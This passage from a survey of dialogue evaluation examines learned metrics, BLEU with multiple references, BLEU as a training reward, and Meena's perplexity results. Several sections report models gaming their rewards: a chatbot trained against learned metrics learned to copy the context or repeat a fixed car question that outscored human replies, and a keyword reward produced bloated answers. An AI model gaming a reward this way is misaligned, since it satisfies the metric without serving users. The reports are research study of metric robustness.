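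Later metrics mostly dropped the reference and judged a reply from its context alone. In *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which adding a comparison with the reference reduced a metric's agreement with people. They consider this natural for open-ended conversation, where a good reply may not resemble the reference.

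Metrics without references were just as easy to exploit. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, trained the chatbot Blenderbot by reinforcement learning, with a metric's score as the reward. They did this for six metrics on each of three datasets. The chatbot usually learned to copy the context, give the same reply every time, or fill a fixed template with words from the context, whereas training on a good measure of quality should have improved its replies. With MAUDE as the reward on everyday conversations, it learned to say that it hoped things would work out and then ask "What kind of car did you get?" This reply averaged 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.898 for real human replies.

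The researchers also scored copies of the context as replies, and these scored higher than the human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations of metric and dataset. One metric uses the probability that Blenderbot's language model gives to a reply, so it is related to generated-text perplexity. It scored the copies above the human replies on all three datasets. A metric called ATT consistently scored copies below human replies, but it gave very high scores to strings of exclamation marks and repeated words.

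Some of these metrics agreed quite well with people on ordinary replies. The full version of USR, which combines several models, had correlations with human judgement between 0.56 and 0.59, far higher than any in the 2016 study. The chatbots and people who produced those replies were not trying to raise the score. Training against a metric produces unusual replies, and nobody has checked whether the scores still agree with human judgement on them.

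Gao and colleagues had warned of this in 2018, arguing that a metric with thousands or millions of learned parameters gives a chatbot more to exploit than BLEU, which has almost none. BLEU also compares each reply with a reference that the chatbot has not seen, so copying the context barely raises the score unless the reference repeats it. This makes BLEU harder to manipulate, but no more accurate at scoring replies that were not made to manipulate it.

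More recent work often uses large language models as judges. *DRE* (2025) presents one such method and includes BLEU and vector extrema among its baselines. These judges can also be manipulated, and *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that their resistance to attack depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

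## Whether more and better references make BLEU reliable

In the 2016 test, BLEU compared each reply with a single recorded one. BLEU's inventors expected several references, so the low correlations may reflect a poor test set rather than a poor metric. If so, the reply about the Turing film scored 0 only because the test set contained no reply that accepted the invitation. Researchers have tested this explanation on casual conversation, with references from people, and on assistants' answers to instructions, with references mostly from language models.

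### How BLEU uses several references

With several references, each n-gram in the generated reply can match any of them. For a generated reply *h* and references *r₁* to *r_J*, the precision for n-grams of length *n* is

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\max_{j}\,\min\{\#_g(h),\,\#_g(r_j)\}}{\sum_{g}\#_g(h)}$$

The sums run over the different n-grams *g* in the reply, and #_g(*x*) is the number of times *g* occurs in text *x*. The minimum is the usual cap on repeated n-grams, and the maximum is over references, so *g* gets the most credit that any one reference gives it. For a whole test set, both sums also run over all contexts.

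Suppose the context is again "Where do you go to relax?" and there are three references: "i love the beach in summer", "my garden when it is sunny" and "a cafe with coffee and cake". The reply "mostly my garden with coffee" scored 0 against the first reference alone. Against all three, four of its five words and two of its four word pairs match. Each reference has six words, so the brevity penalty is e^(1−6/5), or 0.82, and BLEU-2 is 0.52.

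Some researchers instead score the reply against each reference separately and keep the highest score. The same reply then gets only 0.26, because no single reference contains both "my garden" and "with coffee". The standard method gives higher scores to replies that combine ideas from several people, but also to nonsense. "The beach with coffee my garden" gets a BLEU-2 of 0.77, because all six of its words and three of its five word pairs occur somewhere in the references.

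Extra references help generic replies too. In the earlier example, "I don't know" matches a single reference 30% of the time and any given specific reply matches 7% of the time. With five references from different people, a reply that a share *p* of people would give matches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, which is 83% for "I don't know" and 30% for a specific reply. The generic reply is more than four times as likely to match with one reference and less than three times as likely with five, but it remains more likely to match with any number of references unless the people who write them avoid generic replies.

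### Casual conversation

Extra references for a recorded conversation have to come from elsewhere. In *deltaBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) took them from other conversations. They began with 2,114 Twitter exchanges, nearly all rated highly by crowdworkers. For each one, they searched a collection of 29 million exchanges for the 15 with the most similar messages and replies, and used those replies as extra references. Five crowdworkers then rated how well each reference suited the original conversation, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights between −1 and 1.

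Their metric, deltaBLEU, replaces the precision with a weighted version, where *w_j* is the weight of reference *j*:

$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\max_{j:\,g\in r_j}\,w_j\min\{\#_g(h),\,\#_g(r_j)\}}{\sum_{g}\max_{j}\,w_j\,\#_g(h)}$$

For example, one message suggested playing in the rain. A reference about loving the sound of thunder had a weight of 0.9, while "ohh i love that song" had a weight of −0.2. The word pair "i love" occurs in both references, so it counts 0.9, the higher weight. If "that song" occurs only in the second reference, it counts −0.2 and lowers the score. When all weights are 1, deltaBLEU is identical to BLEU.

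Crowdworkers also rated replies from seven systems, including a random baseline. The researchers compared the systems in pairs on blocks of 100 replies and checked whether differences in metric scores followed differences in ratings. BLEU-2 had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with one reference and 0.34 with all references weighted at least 0.6. Adding the poorer references lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.32, because BLEU gives equal credit for matching good and bad references. DeltaBLEU reached 0.48 with the full set. These correlations are for blocks of 100 replies, so they are not comparable with the 2016 correlations for single replies.

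The human weights therefore helped more than the extra references did. They also required more work, because people have to rate every reference in a new test set, although developers can then reuse the ratings for any number of chatbots. The search for references may have limited the gain for BLEU. The researchers looked for replies that resembled the recorded one, so they were less likely to find good replies with different ideas.

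Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* by asking people to write new replies. They took 1,000 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of written everyday conversations, and cut them at different points to get 6,740 contexts. A crowdworker wrote four different replies for each context. Other workers checked 100 of the contexts and rated 92% of the new replies and 95% of the original ones as appropriate or very appropriate.

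To test the metrics, the researchers collected five replies to each of 100 contexts, four from chatbots and one from a person, and workers rated how appropriate each reply was. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the ratings rose from 0.03 with the original reference alone to 0.21 with all five references. Every other metric also improved. These results use the highest score against any single reference, not the standard method of pooling n-grams.

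In one example, a restaurant customer asks for the check. People gave a chatbot's reply, "sure, i 'll grab it and be right with you", the top rating of 5. Its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 against the recorded reply, which asked how everything was. One of the new references promised to be right back with the check, which raised the score to 0.33.

The extra references also corrected an implausible ranking. With a single reference, BLEU-2 scored human replies at 0.051 over the whole test set, below three of the four chatbots. With several references, human replies scored 0.164 and the best chatbot 0.106. One worker wrote all four new replies to a context, so the human reply may have resembled some of its references because the same person wrote them. Even with the extra references, two embedding metrics, greedy matching and vector extrema, ranked one chatbot above people.

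Correlations rose sharply until there were three to five references, then slowly until about seven, and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues concluded that four to eight references cover enough of the possible replies. They also suggested collecting more for contexts such as "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?", which has fewer possible answers.

Several references can also help measure whether a chatbot can give varied replies. The researchers had each system produce several replies to a context, took the score of the best-matching reply for each reference, and averaged these scores. With BLEU-2 as the matching score, this average correlated at 0.21 with human ratings of diversity. A common measure that counts how many different word pairs a system uses correlated at −0.13, because it also rewards varied replies that make no sense in context.

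*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a larger dataset built from the same conversations. The dataset, *DailyDialog++*, has five new relevant replies for each of 19,071 contexts. The writers were told to avoid short generic replies such as "Okay" and to use at least eight to ten words.

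For 11,429 of the contexts, they also wrote five adversarial replies each, which reuse or echo words from the context but don't answer it. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are a piece of cake and that he or she can do 30 a minute. "Start your timer, here we go" is a relevant reply. An adversarial reply is an offer of a piece of cake before the gym.

The main test measured how well a metric could separate relevant replies from replies to other conversations. Each relevant reply served in turn as the candidate, with the other four available as references. BLEU-2's correlation with the correct label was 0.22 with one reference and 0.40 with four, and its accuracy rose from 58% to 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used the cutoff score that worked best on separate validation data, which favored BLEU. The method of combining references made little difference.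 The correlation was 0.40 with pooled n-grams, 0.39 with the average score over the references and 0.36 with the highest.

| Metric | Gupta and colleagues: one reference | Gupta and colleagues: five references | DailyDialog++: one reference | DailyDialog++: four references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
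| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The Gupta columns are Spearman correlations with ratings of mostly machine-written replies. The DailyDialog++ columns show how well scores separated relevant human replies from random ones, which is an easier task. In DailyDialog++, BLEU used n-grams pooled across references, while the other metrics used the highest score against any one reference.

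DeltaBLEU did worse than plain BLEU on DailyDialog++, with a correlation of 0.29. Galley and colleagues had suggested that random replies might be useful as negative references. Sai and colleagues tried this, weighting relevant references 1 and random replies −1. A random reply contains many ordinary words that a good reply might also use, so these penalties may have been mostly noise. DeltaBLEU's gain in 2015 probably depended on human ratings of each reference for that particular context.

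The researchers reported results on the adversarial replies only for trained metrics. The best, DEB, is a neural network trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges and then on DailyDialog++. It was 88% accurate with random replies and 67% accurate with adversarial ones. After further training that included adversarial replies, it reached 93% on them. BLEU could also have trouble with such replies when the references repeat words from the context, as references for the push-ups conversation may well do.

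Both DailyDialog studies support the view that single-reference tests had underrated BLEU. But even with several references, BLEU correlated only weakly with the quality of a single reply. The correlation of 0.21, measured on 500 replies, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.29. Since the gains had almost stopped by eight references, more references of the same kind would probably not have made BLEU reliable.

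### Assistants' answers

BLEU did much better in a 2025 test on answers from AI assistants. Chang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people give a prompt to two unnamed language models and choose the better answer. After removing ties and very short or long texts and sampling at random, they had 889 comparisons. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They checked how often people had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

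With five references, BLEU agreed with the human vote 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. The researchers also tested two reward models, which are neural networks trained on human preferences to score answers. The smaller, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the human vote 76.7% of the time. For the larger, with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its account of the experiment, without explaining the discrepancy. BLEU was therefore 1.4 or 3.4 points behind the larger model. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU came close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

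Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both strong models at the time, gave more than 72% agreement, while one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer answer.

The number of references seems to have mattered less. Agreement rose as the researchers added references, up to five, but they added them in a fixed order. The set of two came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's reference was first included in the set of four, so the rise reflects better references as well as more of them. Agreement was at most about 2 points higher with five references than with a single one from Claude or GPT-4o.

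Length also mattered. Gemini's references gave only 69.5% agreement. They were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the models that wrote references, agreement had a correlation of −0.78 with the difference in length between references and answers. The researchers suggest that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful matches.

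The brevity penalty offers another explanation. Suppose one answer has 100 words and the other 120. If the reference has 450 words, the penalties are e^(−3.5) and e^(−2.75), which favors the longer answer by 2.1 to 1. If the reference has 160 words, the advantage is only 1.3 to 1. As references get very long, BLEU therefore comes closer to simply picking the longer answer. This fits the result for Gemini, which falls between the length rule and the better references. Length alone doesn't explain BLEU's success, though, because the penalty and the n-gram precisions each agreed with people less well on their own than BLEU did.

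### BLEU as a training reward

A metric that agrees with votes on existing answers isn't necessarily safe to train on, as the chatbot that kept asking about cars showed. Chang and colleagues therefore trained models to get higher BLEU scores, using a method called BLEUBERI. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer gets a BLEU score against a reference. The GRPO (group relative policy optimization) algorithm then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

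The researchers trained models on 5,000 prompts, which they chose from a pool of 50,000 because the untrained model's answers had especially low BLEU scores. People wrote about 45% of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained other models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of BLEU, or by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict the reference answers token by token. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the results on four benchmarks. The table shows the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, where higher is better.

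| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | ArenaHard v1 | ArenaHard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 67.3 | 22.1 | 9.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 72.1 | 31.4 | 13.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 76.8 | 29.8 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 45.9 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 70.8 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 65.4 | 44.6 |
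| Official instruction-tuned version | 78.8 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 70.9 | 51.2 |

Training with BLEU raised the average by about 10 points, nearly as much as training with the reward model, but supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps did slightly better than BLEU. It also did better on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, at 37.7 against 33.8, and about equally well on Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised fine-tuning in effect minimizes the model's perplexity on the references, so the references were about as useful, or more useful, when the model learned to predict them than when it was trained with BLEU.

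Two of the paper's coauthors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-trained models, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second judge therefore preferred the reward-trained model's answer in 47.5% of pairs, and if more than 5% of pairs were ties, that model won more often than it lost. The judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The comparison suggests that the models were similar in quality, but it is too small and its results too uneven to rule out a modest difference.

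Training with BLEU did not make the model write obvious nonsense. On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2. When a program checked the models' claims against web search results, the BLEU-trained model had the best factual score on two of three question sets and tied with the model trained with the reward model on the third. It began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contained this word, so BLEU is unlikely to have caused the habit.

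More references did not clearly help in training either. On a smaller set of 1,000 prompts, a model trained with five references averaged 44.2, while one trained with only the dataset's own averaged 45.3. Training with references from Gemini alone gave 34.6, almost no improvement on the base model. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens in the wider pool, but training capped answers at 512, so many answers could not have matched their length.

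Later comparisons have been less favorable to BLEU. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, also trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward, using different prompts and benchmarks. The model averaged 31.6 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 11.6 for the base model, 36.3 for supervised fine-tuning and 37.3 for a reward model. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which scored 39.8. They also chose their prompts at random, which could account for some of BLEU's deficit, since random selection lowered the average from 45.3 to 40.7 in Chang and colleagues' tests on 1,000 prompts.

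The rival method still uses references, but it rewards only some of their words. A language model picks keywords, about 15% of each reference, and the reward depends on whether they appear in the answer in the right order. Short programs also check features such as length and formatting. On Qwen2.5-3B, the method averaged 31.1, against 23.8 for BLEU. When Jiang and colleagues chose the keywords at random, the average fell to 27.0, so the choice of keywords matters. Using one reference instead of three lowered the average only from 31.1 to 30.7.

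They also tried rewarding the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, and the average fell to 17.8. The model had learned to write extremely long answers to fit in as many keywords as possible. BLEU discourages this because extra words that don't match the references lower its precision.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a reward model beat the BLEUBERI version by about 13 points on average on open-ended benchmarks. However, the better model had also learned to reason before answering, so the reward was not the only difference between the two. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, human judges preferred models trained with a learned similarity measure over models trained with traditional metrics. These results suggest that BLEU is a usable reward when good references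 are available, but not the best one.

### Why BLEU did better on assistants' answers

The studies of casual conversation report correlations and the Chatbot Arena test reports percentages, but a rough conversion is possible. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the metric picks the better of two random replies with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

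Gupta and colleagues' Spearman correlation of 0.21 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.22, or agreement of about 57%. Agreement on Chatbot Arena was 74%, also with five references. Part of this gap arises because Chang and colleagues removed ties, which are the hardest cases. Length also helped BLEU on Chatbot Arena, where the longer answer won 65% of the time.

The Chatbot Arena test also compared two answers to the same prompt, using the same references. Gupta and colleagues calculated their correlation across replies to 100 different contexts, and some references are easier to match than others for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing replies within a context removes this source of error. This difference is probably not the main explanation, though, because Galley and colleagues also compared systems on the same contexts, and BLEU's correlation reached only 0.34. Their systems included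 five versions of the same program, which may have made differences between systems harder to detect.

Long answers also contain more word sequences for BLEU to count, so a single accidental match affects the score less. A six-word reply has five word pairs, so one such match changes its word-pair precision by 20 percentage points. In a 200-word answer, it changes the precision by half a point. Galley and colleagues found that correlations rose when they scored more replies together, which supports this explanation. But their blocks of 100 replies contained far more text than a typical answer from an assistant, and BLEU still did only moderately well, so the amount of text seems to be only part of the reason.

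Another possible reason is that facts and instructions constrain an assistant's answer more than a remark constrains a friend's reply. In one Chatbot Arena example, the user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. Like the reference, the answer with the higher BLEU score had a heading for each language and gave the figure of 6.1 billion. In another example, the user asked for a verdict in JSON, a structured data format, on some financial advice. The answer in JSON matched the reference better than one in ordinary prose.

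Results by subject area complicate this explanation. Chang and colleagues sorted 18,219 comparisons by topic and scored them with BLEU against one reference from Claude. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people can write the same solution in many ways. Questions in these subjects often have one right answer, so BLEU should have done well on them if factual constraint mattered most. It came closest to the reward models on code and on writing, a category made up mostly of creative writing, other composition and role-play. BLEU's reliability may depend more on whether good answers share words and layout than on whether they agree on the facts, but Chang and colleagues did not test this directly.

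The evidence is strongest for the quality of the references. On Chatbot Arena, changing only the model that wrote the reference raised agreement from 60.9% to more than 72%. In the 2015 study, which covered casual conversation, adding weights assigned by people to the references raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.48. But better references cannot help much when a chatbot is meant to reply differently from people, for example more politely.

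None of these studies used references from a strong language model to score casual conversation. Using such references to score the replies that Gupta and colleagues' workers rated would help separate the effect of better references from that of the task. Casual conversation might still be harder for BLEU, because five excellent replies to "What did you do yesterday?" could describe five different days.

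## Google's Meena chatbot: perplexity that tracked human ratings

The best-known evidence for perplexity comes from Meena, a neural network chatbot built at Google. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained several versions of Meena and had people rate the replies. Versions with lower perplexity got better ratings, and the relationship was very close. This surprised the researchers because the 2016 study and its follow-up had found little or no relationship between human ratings and scores such as BLEU.

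Meena learned from public social media conversations by predicting each message from up to seven earlier messages in the thread. The researchers dropped messages that contained links, looked offensive or occurred more than 100 times. The last rule probably removed many generic replies, since people post "I don't know" far more often than that. The remaining text came to 40 billion words, and the largest network had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained Meena only to minimize perplexity. The best version reached a perplexity of 10.2 on held-out conversations, with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens.

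### Sensibleness and specificity

Crowdworkers first judged whether each reply made sense in its context. Their instructions were to reject anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" makes sense as a response to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about being a fan of Roger Federer is specific.

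The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of two percentages, the share of replies judged sensible and the share judged specific. A reply that isn't sensible is also counted as not specific, so each reply scores one point if it is both, half a point if it is only sensible, and zero otherwise.

The researchers added the second question because a dull chatbot can score well on sensibleness alone. To show this, they wrote GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft that was plainly better at conversation. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. DialoGPT therefore has the higher SSA, 51% to 35%.

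The ratings came from two kinds of test. In one, each chatbot replied to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five workers labeled each reply. In the other, workers held 100 conversations with each model about anything they liked. The chatbot opened with "Hi!", the conversation ran for 14 to 28 turns, and the workers labeled the chatbot's replies as they went. Human replies scored 82% on the fixed contexts and 86% in free conversation, where 97% were sensible and 75% specific.

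Individual labels were not very reliable. On the fixed contexts, workers agreed 76% of the time about sensibleness and 66% of the time about specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averages over many replies were much steadier. When the researchers tested the best version seven times in each setting, sampling new replies each time, its SSA had a standard deviation of 2 points on the fixed contexts and 1 point in free conversation. SSA also correlated closely with separate judgements of whether replies looked human.

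### The correlation with perplexity

*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) compares eight versions of Meena. The versions differed in size, network design and length of training, and some learned partly from another model's predictions. The researchers plotted each version's SSA against its perplexity and fitted a straight line, which accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation (R² = 0.93) and 94% on the fixed contexts (R² = 0.94). On the fixed contexts, sensibleness and specificity were each about as closely related to perplexity. The version with a perplexity of 10.2 had the highest SSA, 72%.

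Adiwardana and colleagues concluded that the better a model predicts what people say, the more sensible and specific its replies become. They suggested that a model might reach the human score of 86% if researchers could lower perplexity further.

The ratings and the perplexities came from different conversations, so a shared test set can't explain the correlation. The researchers measured perplexity on social media replies, while workers rated replies to contexts that the researchers had compiled or that arose in free chat.

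There is also a plausible reason for specificity to rise as perplexity falls. Unlike the bland model in the earlier example, a model that predicts people's replies well has to give specific replies a probability close to how often people use them.

A similar argument applies to sensibleness. Meena sampled its replies token by token, so one badly chosen token could make a reply nonsensical. Suppose two models are identical except that the first gives such tokens 1% of its probability at each step and the second gives them 3%. The first model then has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of producing a 20-token reply without any of them, and the second has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰). If human replies never contain these tokens, the second model's perplexity is only 2% higher (a factor of 0.99/0.97), for example 10.4 instead of 10.2.

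A small difference in perplexity can therefore accompany a large difference in ratings. But a model could also lower its perplexity by 2% by predicting punctuation or slang better, and raters might not notice. Perplexity tracks quality well only if the models being compared improve together at the predictions that raters notice and at those they don't. This is likely when the models are versions of one design that differ in size or training time.

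### How far the result reaches

All eight versions used the same training data, vocabulary and decoding method. Their perplexities are therefore comparable, but the study did not test perplexity across different kinds of chatbot. Four other chatbots received SSA ratings in free conversation: Mitsuku and Cleverbot scored 56%, DialoGPT 48% and XiaoIce 31%. The researchers reported no perplexity for any of them, so Meena's large lead is not further evidence for the correlation.

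The result also rests on only eight versions. If they count as independent, the 95% confidence interval for an R-squared of 0.93 runs from about 0.66 to 0.99. The relationship is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it may be weaker than the published figure. The versions ranged from weak to strong, whereas a developer usually has the harder task of choosing between two strong ones.

The study also doesn't show how much better perplexity is than BLEU. The weak correlations from 2016 were for single replies, while each point in the Meena study is an average for a whole model, which is much less noisy. Adiwardana and colleagues reported no BLEU scores for their eight versions, and BLEU might have risen with SSA too.

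Google's researchers also said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The lowest achievable perplexity on these conversations is unknown. If it is higher than the perplexity at which the fitted line reaches the human score of 86%, no model following the trend could reach that score.

Other researchers could not repeat the test. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) points out that Google did not release the model, the fixed contexts or the exact wording of the questions.

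A small test from outside Google gave a similar result. In *Low-Resource Adaptation of Open-Domain Generative Chatbots*, Gerhard-Young, Anantha and colleagues (2021) compared two sizes of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot with two models they had built from the smaller one. On conversations about films, the ranking by perplexity matched the ranking by SSA.

| Chatbot | Perplexity | Sensibleness | Specificity | SSA |
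|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7 billion parameters | 15.62 | 80.42% | 92.70% | 86.56% |
| Adapted model, 276 million | 16.44 | 80.38% | 91.95% | 86.17% |
| Adapted model, 186 million | 18.49 | 78.28% | 89.12% | 83.70% |
| BlenderBot, 90 million | 33.51 | 72.60% | 83.10% | 77.85% |

This is weak support. Two rankings of four chatbots would match by luck one time in 24. The two sizes of BlenderBot also have different vocabularies, so their perplexities are not strictly comparable. If the adapted models kept the smaller BlenderBot's vocabulary, only three of the four perplexities are comparable, and rankings of three would match by luck one time in six. The SSA scores aren't comparable with Google's either. Every chatbot in the table scored higher on specificity than on sensibleness, which is impossible under Google's rule that a reply must be sensible to count as specific.

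Later writers sometimes overstated the scope of the Meena result. Gerhard-Young and colleagues wrote that the correlation held "among numerous state-of-the-art chatbots", but it held among versions of a single chatbot. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022), in *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, cited the result as general support for perplexity, then warned that very low perplexity can indicate repetitive text. That warning applies to the perplexity of generated text, whereas the Meena study measured perplexity on held-out text.

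The range of conversation was narrow as well. The fixed contexts were mostly social chat and questions typical of Turing tests, and Adiwardana and colleagues noted that they left out simple arithmetic and factual questions such as how fast a cheetah runs. Free conversation was hardly more varied. For *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) had two annotators classify 50 of the conversations with Meena that Google published. Both annotators labeled 44 as small talk. They did the same for 49 of 50 conversations between people, so the cause was probably the instruction to chat about anything rather than Meena's limitations. The close agreement between the two settings is therefore little evidence about advice, arguments or other kinds of talk.

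### Better ratings at the same perplexity

Perplexity describes the trained network, and Meena's replies also depended on a decoding method called sample-and-rank. The program samples *N* complete replies and outputs the one to which the network gives the highest probability. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the sampling is. If the network gives token *i* a raw score of *z_i*, the program samples it with probability

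$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At a temperature *T* of 1, these are the network's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor common tokens. For example, a temperature of 0.88 changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.83 and 0.17. Adiwardana and colleagues used this temperature and 20 samples for all eight versions.

On the fixed contexts, choosing the most probable reply from 20 samples raised SSA by about 10 points compared with using a single sample. Increasing the number of samples to 400 made replies less sensible than with 20 and barely more specific.

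The researchers then improved the best version without retraining it. They limited sampling to the 40 most probable tokens at each step, with a temperature of 1, and then added a filter against repetition.

| Version of Meena | Held-out perplexity | SSA in free conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Base version: 20 samples, temperature 0.88 | 10.2 | 72% |
| 20 samples from the 40 most probable tokens, temperature 1 | 10.2 | 74% |
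| The same, with the repetition filter | 10.2 | 79% |

These changes closed half of the 14-point gap between the base version and people, but perplexity could not reflect any of the gain because the network stayed the same. Computing perplexity from the altered probabilities would not have helped, because the change that raised SSA to 74% rules out all but 40 tokens. Any human reply that contains one of the others then has a probability of zero, which makes the perplexity infinite, the worst possible score.

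The repetition filter produced most of the gain. About a third of the free conversations with the base version contained replies that partly repeated earlier ones, usually toward the end. In one, Meena said it would love to go to Japan, then gave nearly the same answer when the user asked whether it was lying and again when the user complained of being ignored. The researchers wrote a rule that rejected a candidate reply if it shared a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, which removed most of the repetition.

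Held-out perplexity was unlikely to reveal this repetition, because every earlier turn in the test context comes from a person, and people seldom repeat themselves in this way. In a real conversation, Meena's own replies become part of the context, so one repetition can make the next more probable.

Perplexity did track a related fault, self-contradiction within a single reply. Versions with higher perplexity often produced sentences like "I like pizza, but I don't like it", and the best version did so much less. Such a sentence contains a token that is improbable given the words just before it, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token from the preceding ones.

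### The most probable replies

Adiwardana and colleagues illustrated the effect of decoding with the question "Why do you like the ocean?" They listed ten replies from ordinary sampling and ten from beam search, which looks for the most probable reply. Both lists came from networks of the same design. Here are three replies from each list, with scores based on the log-probability of the reply, where a number closer to zero means a more probable reply:

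| Beam search | Score | Sampling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why don't you like the ocean?" | −1.70 | "I love the beach. I like that it doesn't have anything in it..." | −12.98 |
| "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." | −2.66 | "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in." | −14.62 |
| "Why don't you like the ocean? It's beautiful." | −3.26 | "It's pretty and soothing." | −17.19 |

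The beam search replies are far more probable than the sampled ones but much worse. All ten either ask why the user doesn't like the ocean or say that the speaker doesn't just like it but loves it. The sampled replies differ from one another and mostly answer the question. One describes snorkeling, a move to Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. Some sampled replies also fail, such as one that complains about hot beaches and never mentions the ocean.

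The scores are useful only for comparing the replies with one another. The researchers describe them as averages per token, but a network that guessed at random among 8,000 tokens would average ln(1/8,000), or about −9. If the description were right, the network would have given the sampled replies a lower probability than random guessing would.

One question is weak evidence, but larger experiments have found the same pattern in other kinds of text. For *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 texts that ranged from very improbable to very probable under a language model. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell. Many of the most probable texts just repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's random samples were above that point, so ordinary sampling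 seldom produces such texts, while beam search is designed to find them.

Beam search also did poorly in more recent ratings. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), which concerns continuations of a given text and not dialogue, it had the lowest average rating of the decoding methods, 2.00 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for human writing.

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) offers the explanation that the log-probability of human-like text tends to be close to the average for the model's own samples, while that of the most probable text is well above it. This fits the earlier example of the matching model, whose most probable reply was "I don't know".

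A model can therefore predict human replies well even though its own most probable reply is poor. Adiwardana and colleagues relied on this difference when they argued that a model with low perplexity can produce sensible replies even when sampling at a fairly high temperature, so it does not need to be limited to the most probable replies. The difference also matters when evaluators score a chatbot's output with another language model, since repetitive text can score well.

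### Qualities that SSA left out

SSA measures only part of what makes a good conversation, since workers did not rate empathy or safety. They were supposed to mark factual errors as not sensible, but they gave no separate rating for accuracy, and a worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss an error. In one published conversation, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges* and then named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, who are in neither film, as their main characters.

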